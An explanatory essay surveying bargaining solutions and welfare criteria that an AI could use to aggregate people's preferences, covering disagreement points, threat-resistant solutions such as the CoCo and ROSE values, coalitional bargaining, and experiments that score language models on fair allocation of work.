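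Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has looked for a disagreement point that an AI could use for a whole population. A game theorist might first try the payoff each player can guarantee whatever the others do. For one person among billions, this is the payoff they would get if everyone else did their best to hurt them.

A commenter defended this fallback because it is so low that almost any agreement improves on it. People who understood their position would therefore accept a wide range of deals, and bargaining could never leave anyone worse off than the fallback. Kosoy replied that the fallback can be far worse than not existing.

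The next candidate for the disagreement point is a world without people. This choice fails if one person prefers that world to every alternative, because that person could then veto any change, and the empty world would count as optimal.

### Removing one person at a time

Kosoy's own proposal is recursive. For a group of one, the AI maximizes that person's utility. For a larger group, it goes through three steps:

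1. It removes each member in turn and works out the best outcome for the people who remain, using the same procedure.
2. It sets each person's fallback at the lowest payoff they get in any of these outcomes.
3. It maximizes the product of everyone's gains over these fallbacks.

A person's payoff is usually lowest in the world where they don't exist. Kosoy takes the minimum over all the removals to guarantee that some feasible outcome is at least as good as the fallback for everyone.

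Her test case has n selfish people and one misanthrope, and the AI decides who exists. A selfish person has a utility of 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. The misanthrope's utility is minus the number of people who exist. (He doesn't want to exist either, and nobody minds, so we need to count only the selfish people.)

A selfish person's fallback is 0, from the world without them. The misanthrope's fallback is −n, because without him the AI would let all n of the others exist. Now suppose the AI lets each selfish person exist with probability p. Each of them gains p. The expected number of people is np, so the misanthrope gains n − np, or n(1 − p). The product of the gains is

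pⁿ × n(1 − p)

and it peaks where n(1 − p) = p, which gives p = n/(n + 1). With nine selfish people, each exists with probability 0.9.

This is much better than an empty world. The expected number of people lost is also n/(n + 1), so it stays below one however large the population is. Among 8 billion people, each would face a risk of about one in 8 billion. The result is better still if the others are altruists who care about how many of them exist. An altruist's fallback is then the number who would exist without them, which is already high. On average, about 8.9 of the nine exist instead of 8.1.

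But the AI still sacrifices about one person, on average, to someone whose only wish is that others not exist. Kosoy calls the proposal resistant to outliers, which is true for a single outlier but not for a group. If there are k misanthropes, each one's fallback is the world without him, in which the AI has already made concessions to the other k − 1, and he has to gain something on top of that. If q is the chance that a selfish person exists with k − 1 misanthropes, the Nash product with k of them is largest when that chance falls to qn/(n + k), so the concessions compound with each added misanthrope.

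| Selfish people | Misanthropes | Chance that each selfish person exists |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 90 | 10 | 56% |
| 900 | 100 | 0.4% |

One person in ten is a misanthrope in every row, but in the largest group almost nobody survives.

The commenter who preferred the low fallback also worried about a procedure that treats people's disappearance as acceptable. Kosoy answered that disappearance is only one of the outcomes the AI considers, and that it happens only if enough people want it strongly enough. But the strength of the wish matters less than this suggests, because the choice that maximizes the Nash product doesn't depend on the scale of a person's utilities. A misanthrope who is mildly bothered by other people has as much influence as one who can't bear them, unless he also wants other things.

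Kosoy has described a version in which the AI ignores a person's wishes instead of imagining a world without them, but some people's fallbacks could then be worse than death. For example, if many people wanted to torment a notorious criminal, his fallback would be whatever they agreed to do to him.

### Two rounds of bargaining

Kosoy has also suggested keeping hostile wishes out of the fallback by having the AI bargain twice. In the first round, the fallback is that everyone dies, which is a natural choice if the alternative to this AI is another one that kills everybody. For this round, the AI also replaces each person's utility function with one that treats everyone else's experiences as already being what that person would like. The new function can therefore vary only with that person's own experiences and with facts about the world that nobody experiences. The outcome of this round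 becomes the fallback for a second round, in which the AI uses people's real utility functions.

If the misanthrope also wants something for himself, he can gain from the first round, and he has no reason to oppose the others' existence in that round. In the second round, the AI can't take their existence away unless they get something they prefer. People can still make trades about each other's lives. If Ann's world contains something that disgusts Ben but hardly matters to her, and Ben's contains something that disgusts Ann but hardly matters to him, they can agree to give up both things.

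This resembles Cederborg's rule that an AI should ignore hostile preferences about other people, and it has a similar weakness. A commenter pointed out that one person's experiences may contain another person. Someone might want to experience an enemy's suffering in every detail, which could require the AI to simulate the enemy. Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous theory would let the AI satisfy such a wish without simulating anyone, but did not have such a theory.

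### The status quo and boundaries

A more ordinary fallback is what people have now. In the earlier example, Ann has 20 units, Ben has 30 and the AI can raise the total to 100. If each person's utility equals their units, maximizing the Nash product divides the 50 new units equally, leaving Ann with 45 and Ben with 55. If the fallback instead undoes Ben's theft of 25 units, Ann gets 70 and Ben gets 30, so the choice of baseline matters here as it did for the Pareto restriction.

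A fallback must also stay fixed during the negotiations. Critch (2022) observes in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that it often doesn't. If someone threatens you during a business meeting, you may call the police instead of going home, so their payoff without a deal depends on how they behaved while you were talking. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. A "walk away price" is meaningful only if there is a protected place to walk away to, which for many people is their home.

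Critch suggests that boundaries could provide this protection. A boundary separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. Each party's fallback is what it can do with its own resources behind its boundary. To find someone's fallback, one would first look for a strong physical boundary around them, then for a social convention that protects a boundary. If neither exists, one would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

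The next table applies four of these fallbacks to the nine selfish people and the misanthrope. The first row assumes that a person's worst case is torture with a utility of −5.

| Fallback | Selfish person's utility | Misanthrope's utility | Chance that each selfish person exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else does their worst | −5 | −9 | 40% |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kosoy's recursion | 0 | −9 | 90% |
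| Everyone is safe behind a boundary | 1 | −9 | 100% |

In the first row, nobody wants torture and the AI never uses it, but its possibility makes the selfish people willing to accept a 60% chance of not existing in order to reach an agreement. If torture had a utility of −9 or less, they would accept the empty world.

Boundaries do best here because each person's existence is part of the fallback, so it isn't negotiable. But the misanthrope could veto the creation of a tenth person, because it would leave him below his fallback. A harsher fallback removes vetoes, but it also protects people less and gives more power to anyone whose wishes are dangerous to others.

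Critch presents boundaries as a research idea, which is harder to apply when nobody agrees where the boundary lies. Critch notes that in wars between states, the parties are usually fighting about the boundary itself. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested a series of fallbacks. If a bargain that respects everyone's boundaries fails, the parties try again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and so on until they are in open conflict.

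### Bargaining between moral theories

The same choice arises when the bargainers are moral theories, as in Bostrom's parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor here, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. One can only pick a fallback that leads to sensible decisions. Besides the random dictator, they consider doing nothing and an "anti-utopia point", at which each theory gets the worst available option by its own standards. Their version of the Nash product raises each theory's gain to the power of its probability, so more probable theories count for more.

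To illustrate one problem, they describe Abdullah, who has to choose among four grant applications. One of his theories counts the welfare of all sentient animals, and the other counts only human welfare.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
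| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory favours the rat experiments, so proposing them shouldn't change which application is chosen. But it does if the fallback is the worst available application for each theory. Suppose the theories are equally likely. With all four applications available, the fallback is −50 for the first theory and 0 for the second. Cash then has the largest product of gains, at 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. Without the rat experiments, the fallback is 10 for the first theory and 0 for the second. Eradicating the disease is then chosen, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, because the other two applications score 0.

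Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to take the worst option only from among the Pareto-optimal ones. A superintelligence would need a restriction like this even more than Abdullah does, because its options would include terrible ones that no theory recommends.

The fallback can also let an improbable theory determine the outcome. Suppose there are two options, A and B. A theory with a probability of 99% assigns A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, and a theory with a probability of 1% assigns the reverse. If the fallback is 0 for both theories, the solution is a lottery that gives B a 1% chance. Lowering the likely theory's fallback to −49 raises that chance to 50%, and lowering it to −99 raises it to 100%. The same mechanism let 1% of people claim the entire future in Yudkowsky's example, where the threshold was also 99.

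Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a disagreement point in which each moral theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability. Without an agreement, each share is spent as its theory recommends. Someone who gives a 60% chance to a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% to one that favours soup kitchens would split a donation 60 to 40, unless both theories ranked another use of the money above that split.

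In one example, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours funding contraception. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, her donation is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. Splitting the money equally between fertility treatment and contraception is worth 0 under both theories, because the two programmes cancel out. The Nash solution is to spend it all on malaria nets, which is worth 3 under both.

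An AI could likewise give each person an equal share of its resources as a fallback. But the example shows that people might use their shares against each other, and a share of a superintelligence's resources could do great harm. This fallback would therefore need something like Critch's boundaries to limit how people use their shares.

Even with a good fallback, the result depends on how many choices the theories bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which puts much more weight on the second choice, and common-sense morality, which puts much more weight on the first. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value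 is 0 by either theory's standards. If they bargain over both choices together, she follows common-sense morality on the first and total utilitarianism on the second. She lets the two die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, which has a value of 9 by either theory's standards.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, because nobody can bargain over every decision in their life at once and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at that moment, which in Jenny's case includes both choices. By that standard, an AI that could plan far ahead would have to settle much more in a single bargain than Jenny does.

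In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Side payments

The Nash outcome also depends on what the bargainers can offer each other. In an example from *the geometric importance of side payments*, two people divide 100 tokens. Ann can exchange a token for one cent, and Ben can exchange one for $10 million. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. If they can't also pay each other money, and each person's utility equals the money they receive, the Nash product is largest when each has 50 tokens. Ann then gets 50 cents and Ben gets $500 million.

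This is Pareto optimal only if Ben can't pay Ann. If he can, they do better by giving him all the tokens and dividing the $1 billion he gets for them. The feasible set now contains every division of that sum, and the Nash product is largest when each person has $500 million. Ann's payoff is a billion times what it was, and Ben's is unchanged.

The Nash product ignores scale, so it doesn't distinguish these situations by itself. When both people's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the frontier is the same straight line with and without payments, and the solution is the midpoint. But the midpoint represents 50 cents in one case and $500 million in the other. The post argues that payments supply the missing comparison. If Ben offers Ann $5 million for a token and she accepts, the trade shows that he values it more than she does.

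Commenters disagreed about whether Ann deserves half. One objected that an equal split gives no weight to how much more Ben can get for a token. Another thought that Ann could reasonably expect no more than $1, the most she could get without payments. The post's author replied that the $1 billion exists only if both agree, and that Ben's advantage was luck. The author added that if Ben had paid to acquire it, he should recover his costs before they divided the rest.

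Much of this dispute is about the disagreement point. If each person already owned 50 tokens, Ben's fallback would be $500 million and Ann's 50 cents. An agreement would then add only about $500 million, and splitting that gain equally would leave Ann with $250 million and Ben with $750 million.

The calculation also assumes that each person values every extra dollar equally. In the discussion of Critch's post, John Wentworth noted that this is roughly true when the sums are small. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it fails for the decisions that matter most, such as what superintelligences should do with the resources of the universe. Payments also don't work with someone like Gregg, who accepts no compensation.

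When people do accept compensation, payments can make a harsh bargain less destructive. Suppose the nine selfish people can pay the misanthrope in something that everyone values equally. Kosoy's recursion gave each of the nine a 90% chance of existing, which was worth 0.9 to them. They could instead all exist for certain and each pay him 0.1. Everyone would have the same expected utility as before and nobody would have to die, though the nine would still be paying someone because he wishes they did not exist.

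## Threats in bargaining solutions

The misanthrope benefits because he sincerely wishes that other people did not exist. Some bargaining solutions also reward people for harm they could do but have no wish to do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory in a way that has this effect.

In the first stage, each player declares a threat that they will carry out if negotiations fail. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players bargain from that point as in the 1950 theory. Knowing this, they choose their threats for the effect on the final deal.

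### What makes a threat effective

Suppose Ann and Ben can pay each other in something they value equally, such as money. They will then do whatever produces the largest total, s, and share equally what they gain over the disagreement point. If their threats would leave Ann with a and Ben with b, Ann ends up with

a + (s − a − b)/2 = (s + a − b)/2

and Ben with (s − a + b)/2. Only the difference a − b matters, so Ann profits from a threat that would cost her 1 unit if it would cost Ben 2.

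Ann wants this difference to be as large as possible and Ben wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. The game has a value δ, the largest difference Ann can guarantee and the smallest Ben can hold her to. The final payoffs are (s + δ)/2 for Ann and (s − δ)/2 for Ben.

*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example that one can read as a dispute over pay. Each cell shows Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

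| | Ben keeps 5 | Ben keeps 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann works | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Ann walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If they couldn't make a deal, Ann would work for 1 unit, because walking out would get her nothing. But if she threatens to walk out, Ann's payoff minus Ben's is 0, whereas if she works, Ben can make it −4 by keeping 5 units. So δ is 0 and each gets 3 of the 6 units. In a second version, Ann gets −1 if she walks out when Ben has chosen to keep 5. Carrying out the threat is now worse for her, and her payoff from the deal falls to 2.5.

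In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) reach the same payoffs by splitting the game into two. If A is Ann's payoff from an outcome and B is Ben's, both players get (A + B)/2 in the first game, so they want the same thing. In the second, Ann gets (A − B)/2 and Ben gets (B − A)/2, so it is zero-sum. The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value gives each player the highest payoff in the first game plus that player's value in the second.

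Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who earn $3 and $1 per customer. The airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200, and vendors in the same place share the customers equally. If the vendors don't coordinate, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their total earnings are highest, at $680, when the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and the second earns $80 at the airport.

The shared game is therefore worth $340 to each of them. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, and the first vendor wins $100, half the difference between $300 and $100. Adding this to the first vendor's $340 and subtracting it from the second's gives CoCo values of $440 and $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

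### The value of a button

Suppose Ann and Ben will each get 5 units of utility whatever they do. Ben then acquires a button that would destroy T units of Ann's utility without reducing his own.

| | Ann | Ben | Shared part | Ann's zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves the button alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben presses it | 5 − T | 5 | 5 − T/2 | −T/2 |

The shared part is highest if Ben doesn't press the button, but in the zero-sum part he presses it. The CoCo value is therefore 5 − T/2 for Ann and 5 + T/2 for Ben. If T is 10, Ben gets all 10 units without pressing the button. If T is 20, Ann must also give him 5 units from elsewhere.

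Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on game theory, concludes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that if people adopt the CoCo value as their rule for dividing gains, everyone has a reason to invent increasingly nasty ways to hurt others, for influence in negotiations rather than for actual use. An AI that implemented the CoCo value would give a whole population this incentive.

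The incentive can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a button with T = 10 takes 2 units to build, and Ann can build one too. The table shows what each person has left after building any buttons.

| | Ben builds no button | Ben builds a button |
|---|---|---|
| Ann builds no button | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Ann builds a button | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each side does better by building a button, whatever the other does. So both build one, the threats cancel out, and they have wasted 4 units. The AI could count only the means of harm that existed on some past date, but that would reward whoever was best armed then.

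Kosoy doubted that the role of threats is a flaw. She argued that it seems ugly partly because people feel empathy, which their utility functions should include, and partly because morality reflects agreements people have already reached, so imagining all the threats feels like cancelling those agreements and starting again. Her argument may explain the discomfort, but it does not remove the incentive to build buttons.

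The solution may also be more useful for describing bargaining than for deciding what an AI should do. Kohlberg and Neyman use it in a model of corruption to calculate the value of an official's power to grant building permits. Abreu and Pearce (2015) give Nash's theory a firmer foundation in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two players interact repeatedly and can make contracts. If threats shape real agreements, an AI that ignores them may offer some people less than they could get elsewhere.

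### Shapley values and a common solution

With more than two people, groups can also make threats. The usual way to divide what a group produces is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If people join the group in a random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total, a person's Shapley value is the average amount they receive over all possible orders.

One commenter on Diffractor's work described a factory that produces one unit per worker, but nothing without its owner. With ten workers, each worker's Shapley value is ½, because if everyone arrives in random order, a worker arrives before the owner half the time and adds nothing. The owner gets the other 5 units. If two people own the factory and it needs both of them, a worker adds a unit only when arriving after both, so each worker gets ⅓ and the owners get 6.7 between them. The commenter found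 it troubling that the owners' combined share depends on how many of them there are.

In a game with threats, a coalition's worth depends on what everyone else does. Harsanyi proposed in 1963 that each coalition should play a threat game against all the people outside it. Its threat power is the largest difference it can guarantee between its members' total payoff and everyone else's. Kohlberg and Neyman prove that a person's value is then found by averaging the threat power of all coalitions of each size that include the person, and then averaging those results over all sizes.

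Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have 5 units of utility each, and Ben has a button that can destroy 10 units for either or both of the others. Alone, he can reduce the others to −5 each, so his lead (his side's total minus the other side's) is 5 − (−10) = 15. With one ally, he can reduce the third person to −5, so their lead is 10 − (−5) = 15. All three together have 15. The average of these three figures is 15, so Ben gets all 15 units. The same formula would give him everything in a population of any size if his button could do this to everyone else.

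In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every group also chooses a joint threat, and the resulting settlement is closely related to the Shapley value.

These methods assume that people can pay each other. Diffractor extends them to cases where people can't, using an imaginary currency:

1. Choose a Pareto optimal outcome and see at what rate one person's utility trades off against another's near it.
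2. Use these rates as prices to convert everyone's utility into the currency.
3. Calculate the CoCo value, or its version for many players, and convert the result back into utilities.
4. If this leads back to the original outcome, that outcome is a solution.

In the earlier example, Ann and Ben split 100 units of a good, from which Ann gets utility 2 per unit and Ben gets 1. Raising Ben's utility by 1 lowers Ann's by 2, so his utility counts twice as much as hers in the currency, and every split totals 200. If both get nothing without an agreement, the CoCo value is 100 each. That corresponds to utilities of 100 for Ann and 50 for Ben, which is also the Nash solution.

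Diffractor shows that the procedure gives the Nash solution when people bargain from a fixed fallback, the CoCo value when two people can pay each other, and a modified Shapley value when more than two can. All three are therefore special cases of one solution. Diffractor later found that Harsanyi had already published this solution in 1963.

### Which axiom to give up

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution for two players with five properties:

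- The players' payoffs add up to the highest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome also gets more in the solution.
- If a player receives a fixed bonus in every outcome, the solution gives that player the same bonus.
- Adding an action that only reproduces a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- A player never loses by gaining an additional action.

Any other solution lacks at least one of these properties, and Diffractor argues for giving up the last. Ben's button illustrates the proof. Suppose the button is stuck down, and Ann can release it only by paying Ben T/2. It makes sense for her to pay. If Ben then gains the ability to leave the button alone, the last property implies that his payoff can't fall, so he still gets T/2.

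Diffractor objects that although Ann might be willing to pay someone who can't avoid hurting her, this doesn't mean she should pay someone who can avoid it. An extra option can also be a disadvantage in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A sensible driver swerves if the other car has no steering wheel, but can insist that the other driver sometimes swerve if it has one. Kalai and Kalai defend the property that an extra option never hurts a player. They argue that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, because this helps to maximize the players' total payoff.

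Diffractor first tried making the fallback a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate using a shared random signal but nobody can gain by departing from their part of the plan. Ben then can't threaten to do something he would regret if negotiations failed. When pressing the button costs him a penny, the only fallback is that he leaves it alone, and both get 5.

But many games have several such equilibria. If pressing the button costs nothing, Ben doesn't care whether he presses it, so Ann's fallback could be anything from 5 − T to 5. With more players, it is also unclear what a coalition should expect, since the people outside it might cooperate or fight among themselves. A commenter added that people would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Ben came to enjoy pressing the button even slightly, he would have a reason to press it and could again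 collect about T/2.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor then looked for a threat-resistant solution, meaning one where giving people buttons that destroy others' utility without reducing their own doesn't change anyone's payoff. The solution should also be continuous, so that a tiny change in preferences changes payoffs only slightly. Together, these properties imply that Ann should give up very little to someone who only slightly enjoys hurting her. Players should also get at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves.

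In the simplest case, Ben can act and Ann can only pay. She pays him just enough to choose the action with the highest total instead of his own favourite, and keeps the rest. In the button example, Ben can get 5 by himself and the total is 10, so Ann keeps 5. If pressing the button is itself worth 0.01 to him, he gets 5.01. Diffractor proves that this is the only solution for this case with five particular properties, including threat resistance. Another of the five is that Ben never loses by gaining an action, which Diffractor gives up in the general case.

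When both can act, a coin toss decides who goes first. If it is Ann, she commits to an action and assumes that Ben will respond in his own interest. She then pays him the minimum needed to choose the response with the highest total. Let E₁ be the most she can get this way. Ben next proposes that they switch to the best outcome overall. He guarantees her E₁ and keeps the remaining s − E₁. If he goes first, he gets E₂ and she gets s − E₂. Averaging the two cases gives

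Ann: (s + E₁ − E₂)/2  Ben: (s + E₂ − E₁)/2

The ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value has the same form as Nash's formula, but it replaces the difference between the payoffs from threats with the difference between what each player can extract by going first.

If Ben goes first and presses the button, Ann can get only 5 − T by herself, so he can leave her with less. But the total has also fallen by T, so he still gets only 5. Diffractor proves this in general for "destruction games", in which players may have buttons of any finite strength. Players can press them without loss to themselves and alongside any other action, but everyone's ROSE value is the same as it would be without the buttons.

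The table applies both solutions to the earlier examples.

| Game | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's button with T = 10 (Ann, Ben) | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Dispute over pay (Ann, Ben) | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Hot-dog vendors (first, second) | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |

Threat resistance protects Ann from the button, but it also prevents her from gaining anything by threatening to walk out, which may be the only leverage a badly paid worker has.

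A commenter raised a similar objection about a baker who has made bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value Alice pays one cent. The commenter noted that the baker could instead phone Alice before baking and say that the ingredients cost $1. Alice would then agree to pay $1.01. If she had only a 50% chance of wanting the bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 if she wanted it. The baker would cover the cost but make almost no profit.

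The result depends on what the baker can commit to. If he could announce in advance that he would sell the bread only at a certain price, his ROSE value would be half of what the bread is worth to Alice. The formula treats an honest seller's price the same as a demand backed by a threat, so it remains open to some kinds of extortion.

### Conditional threats and other defects

The theorem covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Diffractor concedes that a conditional threat, which punishes only some responses, can still benefit whoever makes it. Suppose Ann decides whether she or Ben eats a cake worth 10 units to either of them. Ben has a device that can destroy T units of Ann's utility if she eats it.

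| T | Ben's CoCo value | Ben's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

Up to T = 10, the ROSE value gives Ann no more protection than the CoCo value. Above T = 10, making the threat worse gains Ben nothing, because the most he can extract by going first is the whole cake, and he goes first only half the time. Diffractor notes more generally that the gain from such a threat is proportional to what the person making it wants, not to how much the threat would hurt. In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a solution that provably withstands conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

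Another problem is that a game may have several ROSE solutions when the players can't pay each other. Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which one to choose, and repeat this until they are arguing over very little. Diffractor also hasn't proved that every such game has a ROSE solution.

When two people bargain from a fixed fallback, each of these solutions has the advantage of being at least as good for both as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way, provided that the winner can't push the loser below the fallback. The fallback matters only because it limits what each person can demand. If it became much worse for both, they would have reason to change their deal only if the old fallback had been limiting someone's demands.

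Diffractor first extended the ROSE value to more than two players by calculating Shapley values, treating each coalition and its opponents as two big players. This could leave a player with less than they could guarantee alone. In Diffractor's example, one of the players in a shared house is a bomb. It gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and someone can make up for that loss by giving it a dollar. In a house with nine people, this method gives the bomb −0.8. It can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so the agreement fails and the bomb explodes.

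This happens because any coalition that includes the bomb has to give it something in return for cooperating, so most coalitions lose by admitting it. Diffractor's revised version puts all the players in a random order and lets each extract what they can from those who come later, instead of dividing them into two teams. It guarantees everyone at least what they could get alone, and it still resists unconditional buttons.

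### When groups can walk away

Groups may also threaten to leave and cooperate among themselves. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) prove that, under axioms close to Nash's, these threats limit which agreements are eligible, while each person's gain is still measured from their individual fallback. The solution maximizes the product of these gains, possibly with different weights for different people, among agreements that no group can block. A group can block an agreement if it could make all its members better off by leaving.

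Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have 12 units to share and each would get nothing alone. With equal weights, they get 4 each. If Ann and Ben could leave together with 7 units to divide as they liked, the split would stay the same, because they already get 8 between them. If they could leave with 10, they would get 5 each and Carla would get 2. By contrast, any improvement in Ann's individual fallback helps her, as in ordinary Nash bargaining.

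Vohra and Ray also determine which threats are credible by working out what would happen after a group left. Those who left would bargain among themselves by the same rule, and each group would do what is best for its own members given what the others do. Ben's button would not work as a threat in this model if pressing it left him worse off, since he would have no reason to press it after leaving.

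However, a threat to leave can be credible and still prevent a good agreement. In one example, three countries decide how much to spend on reducing pollution, and all three benefit equally from each country's efforts. If the countries are identical, their payoffs are as follows.

| Arrangement | Each cooperating country | Each country acting alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 | – | 10.39 |
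| Two cooperate | 2.89 | 3.50 | 9.27 |
| None cooperate | – | 2.67 | 8.00 |

Each country would rather leave the agreement and benefit from the other two's efforts than accept an equal share of full cooperation. The other two would continue to cooperate, because each gets 2.89 by continuing and 2.67 by stopping. To keep all three countries, an agreement would have to give each at least the 3.50 it could get by leaving. That comes to about 10.49 in total, which is more than full cooperation produces. An AI therefore could not propose a division of the gains that satisfies all three, even though no country wants to hurt another and they can pay each other freely.

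## Experiments with welfare criteria as objectives

Theorems about welfare criteria usually describe an AI that finds the best available outcome. A real system searches imperfectly, so its behavior also depends on its training. Wojtowicz and colleagues only calculated their Community Alignment results, but other researchers have trained or tested working systems on welfare criteria, most often ones that multiply quantities together.

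### Taxing a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated a small economy in which workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers are more skilled and earn much more. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and repeat those that bring a higher reward.

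One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Zheng and colleagues based equality on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which they rescaled so that equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

With two workers, this product is always twice the poorer worker's coins, so the planner in effect follows maximin. If Ann has 30 coins and Ben has 10, productivity is 40, equality is 0.5 and the product is 20. If Ann gets 20 more coins, productivity rises to 60 but equality falls to a third, and the product is still 20. With four workers, the product is a weighted sum of their coins, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from poorest to richest. The objective also leaves out the effort of earning the coins, which the workers dislike.

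A 2020 version of the paper reported that the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a well-known tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner did this even though the workers learned to game the taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Alternating lowers a worker's total tax whenever a schedule taxes extra coins less at higher incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins in a tax period and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 and then nothing pays 60.

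The planner could only tax incomes and share out the revenue equally, so it could not give everything to one worker. An AI that distributes resources directly has more freedom.

### Twenty language models hand out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, used a similar product to score 20 language models from that year. Each model hands out tasks to 12 recipients, smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require several pieces of information. Each task stands for an opportunity to work, so a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it gets. The researchers grouped the tasks into 63 cases of 50, and within each case the same recipients tend to do best. A model must therefore choose between giving these recipients most of the work and sharing it more evenly.

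Shi and colleagues scored models by multiplying fairness by efficiency, so that a model could not score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the answers, which depends on their length. The researchers did not train the models on this score. They also scored some simple rules for comparison.

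| Who hands out the work | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: any of the six highest returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

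Only five of the 20 models beat random choice. The models may have been at a disadvantage because they could see only the three most recent turns, while the rules used complete tallies.

The second-highest score belongs to the most unequal allocation in the table. Its fairness of 0.25 is what would result if three recipients shared all the work equally and the other nine got none. Such an allocation can score well because fairness never exceeds 1, while efficiency has no upper limit. If k of the 12 recipients share all the work equally, fairness is k/12. Cutting the number of recipients from 12 to three therefore divides fairness by four, and the score rises if efficiency more than quadruples. Giving one recipient everything leaves a fairness of 1/12, so it would score higher than an equal division if it made efficiency more than 12 times as high. A Nash product of the recipients' tasks,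 by contrast, would be zero if any recipient got nothing.

A small change to the formula would make the score penalize inequality more. With the rescaled Gini coefficient from the AI Economist, the unequal rule would have a fairness of 0.18 and a score of about 22, well below the best model's 30. The original scores of these two are too close to show which is better. Multiplying the average figures gives about 32 for the model and 31 for the rule, which reverses their order. The original scores differ slightly from these products, presumably because the researchers averaged the scores case by case.

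Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models distributed work less equally than random choice did, but they were also far less efficient than the rule that favoured high returns. Grok-4, for example, was about as efficient as random choice and less fair. Some of the stronger models relied too heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start and gave too little weight to how well recipients actually did. "Utilitarian" is also an odd description, because the number of tasks, and therefore the sum of the recipients' welfare, is roughly the same however a model distributes the work. Efficiency measures the benefit to whoever wants the work done.

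The allocations also depended on the instructions. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they told ten of the models that inequality would be penalized, average fairness rose by 0.08 and efficiency fell by 6.3. Newer models may allocate work differently, but the balance between fairness and efficiency in these models' allocations was not stable enough to count as a welfare criterion.

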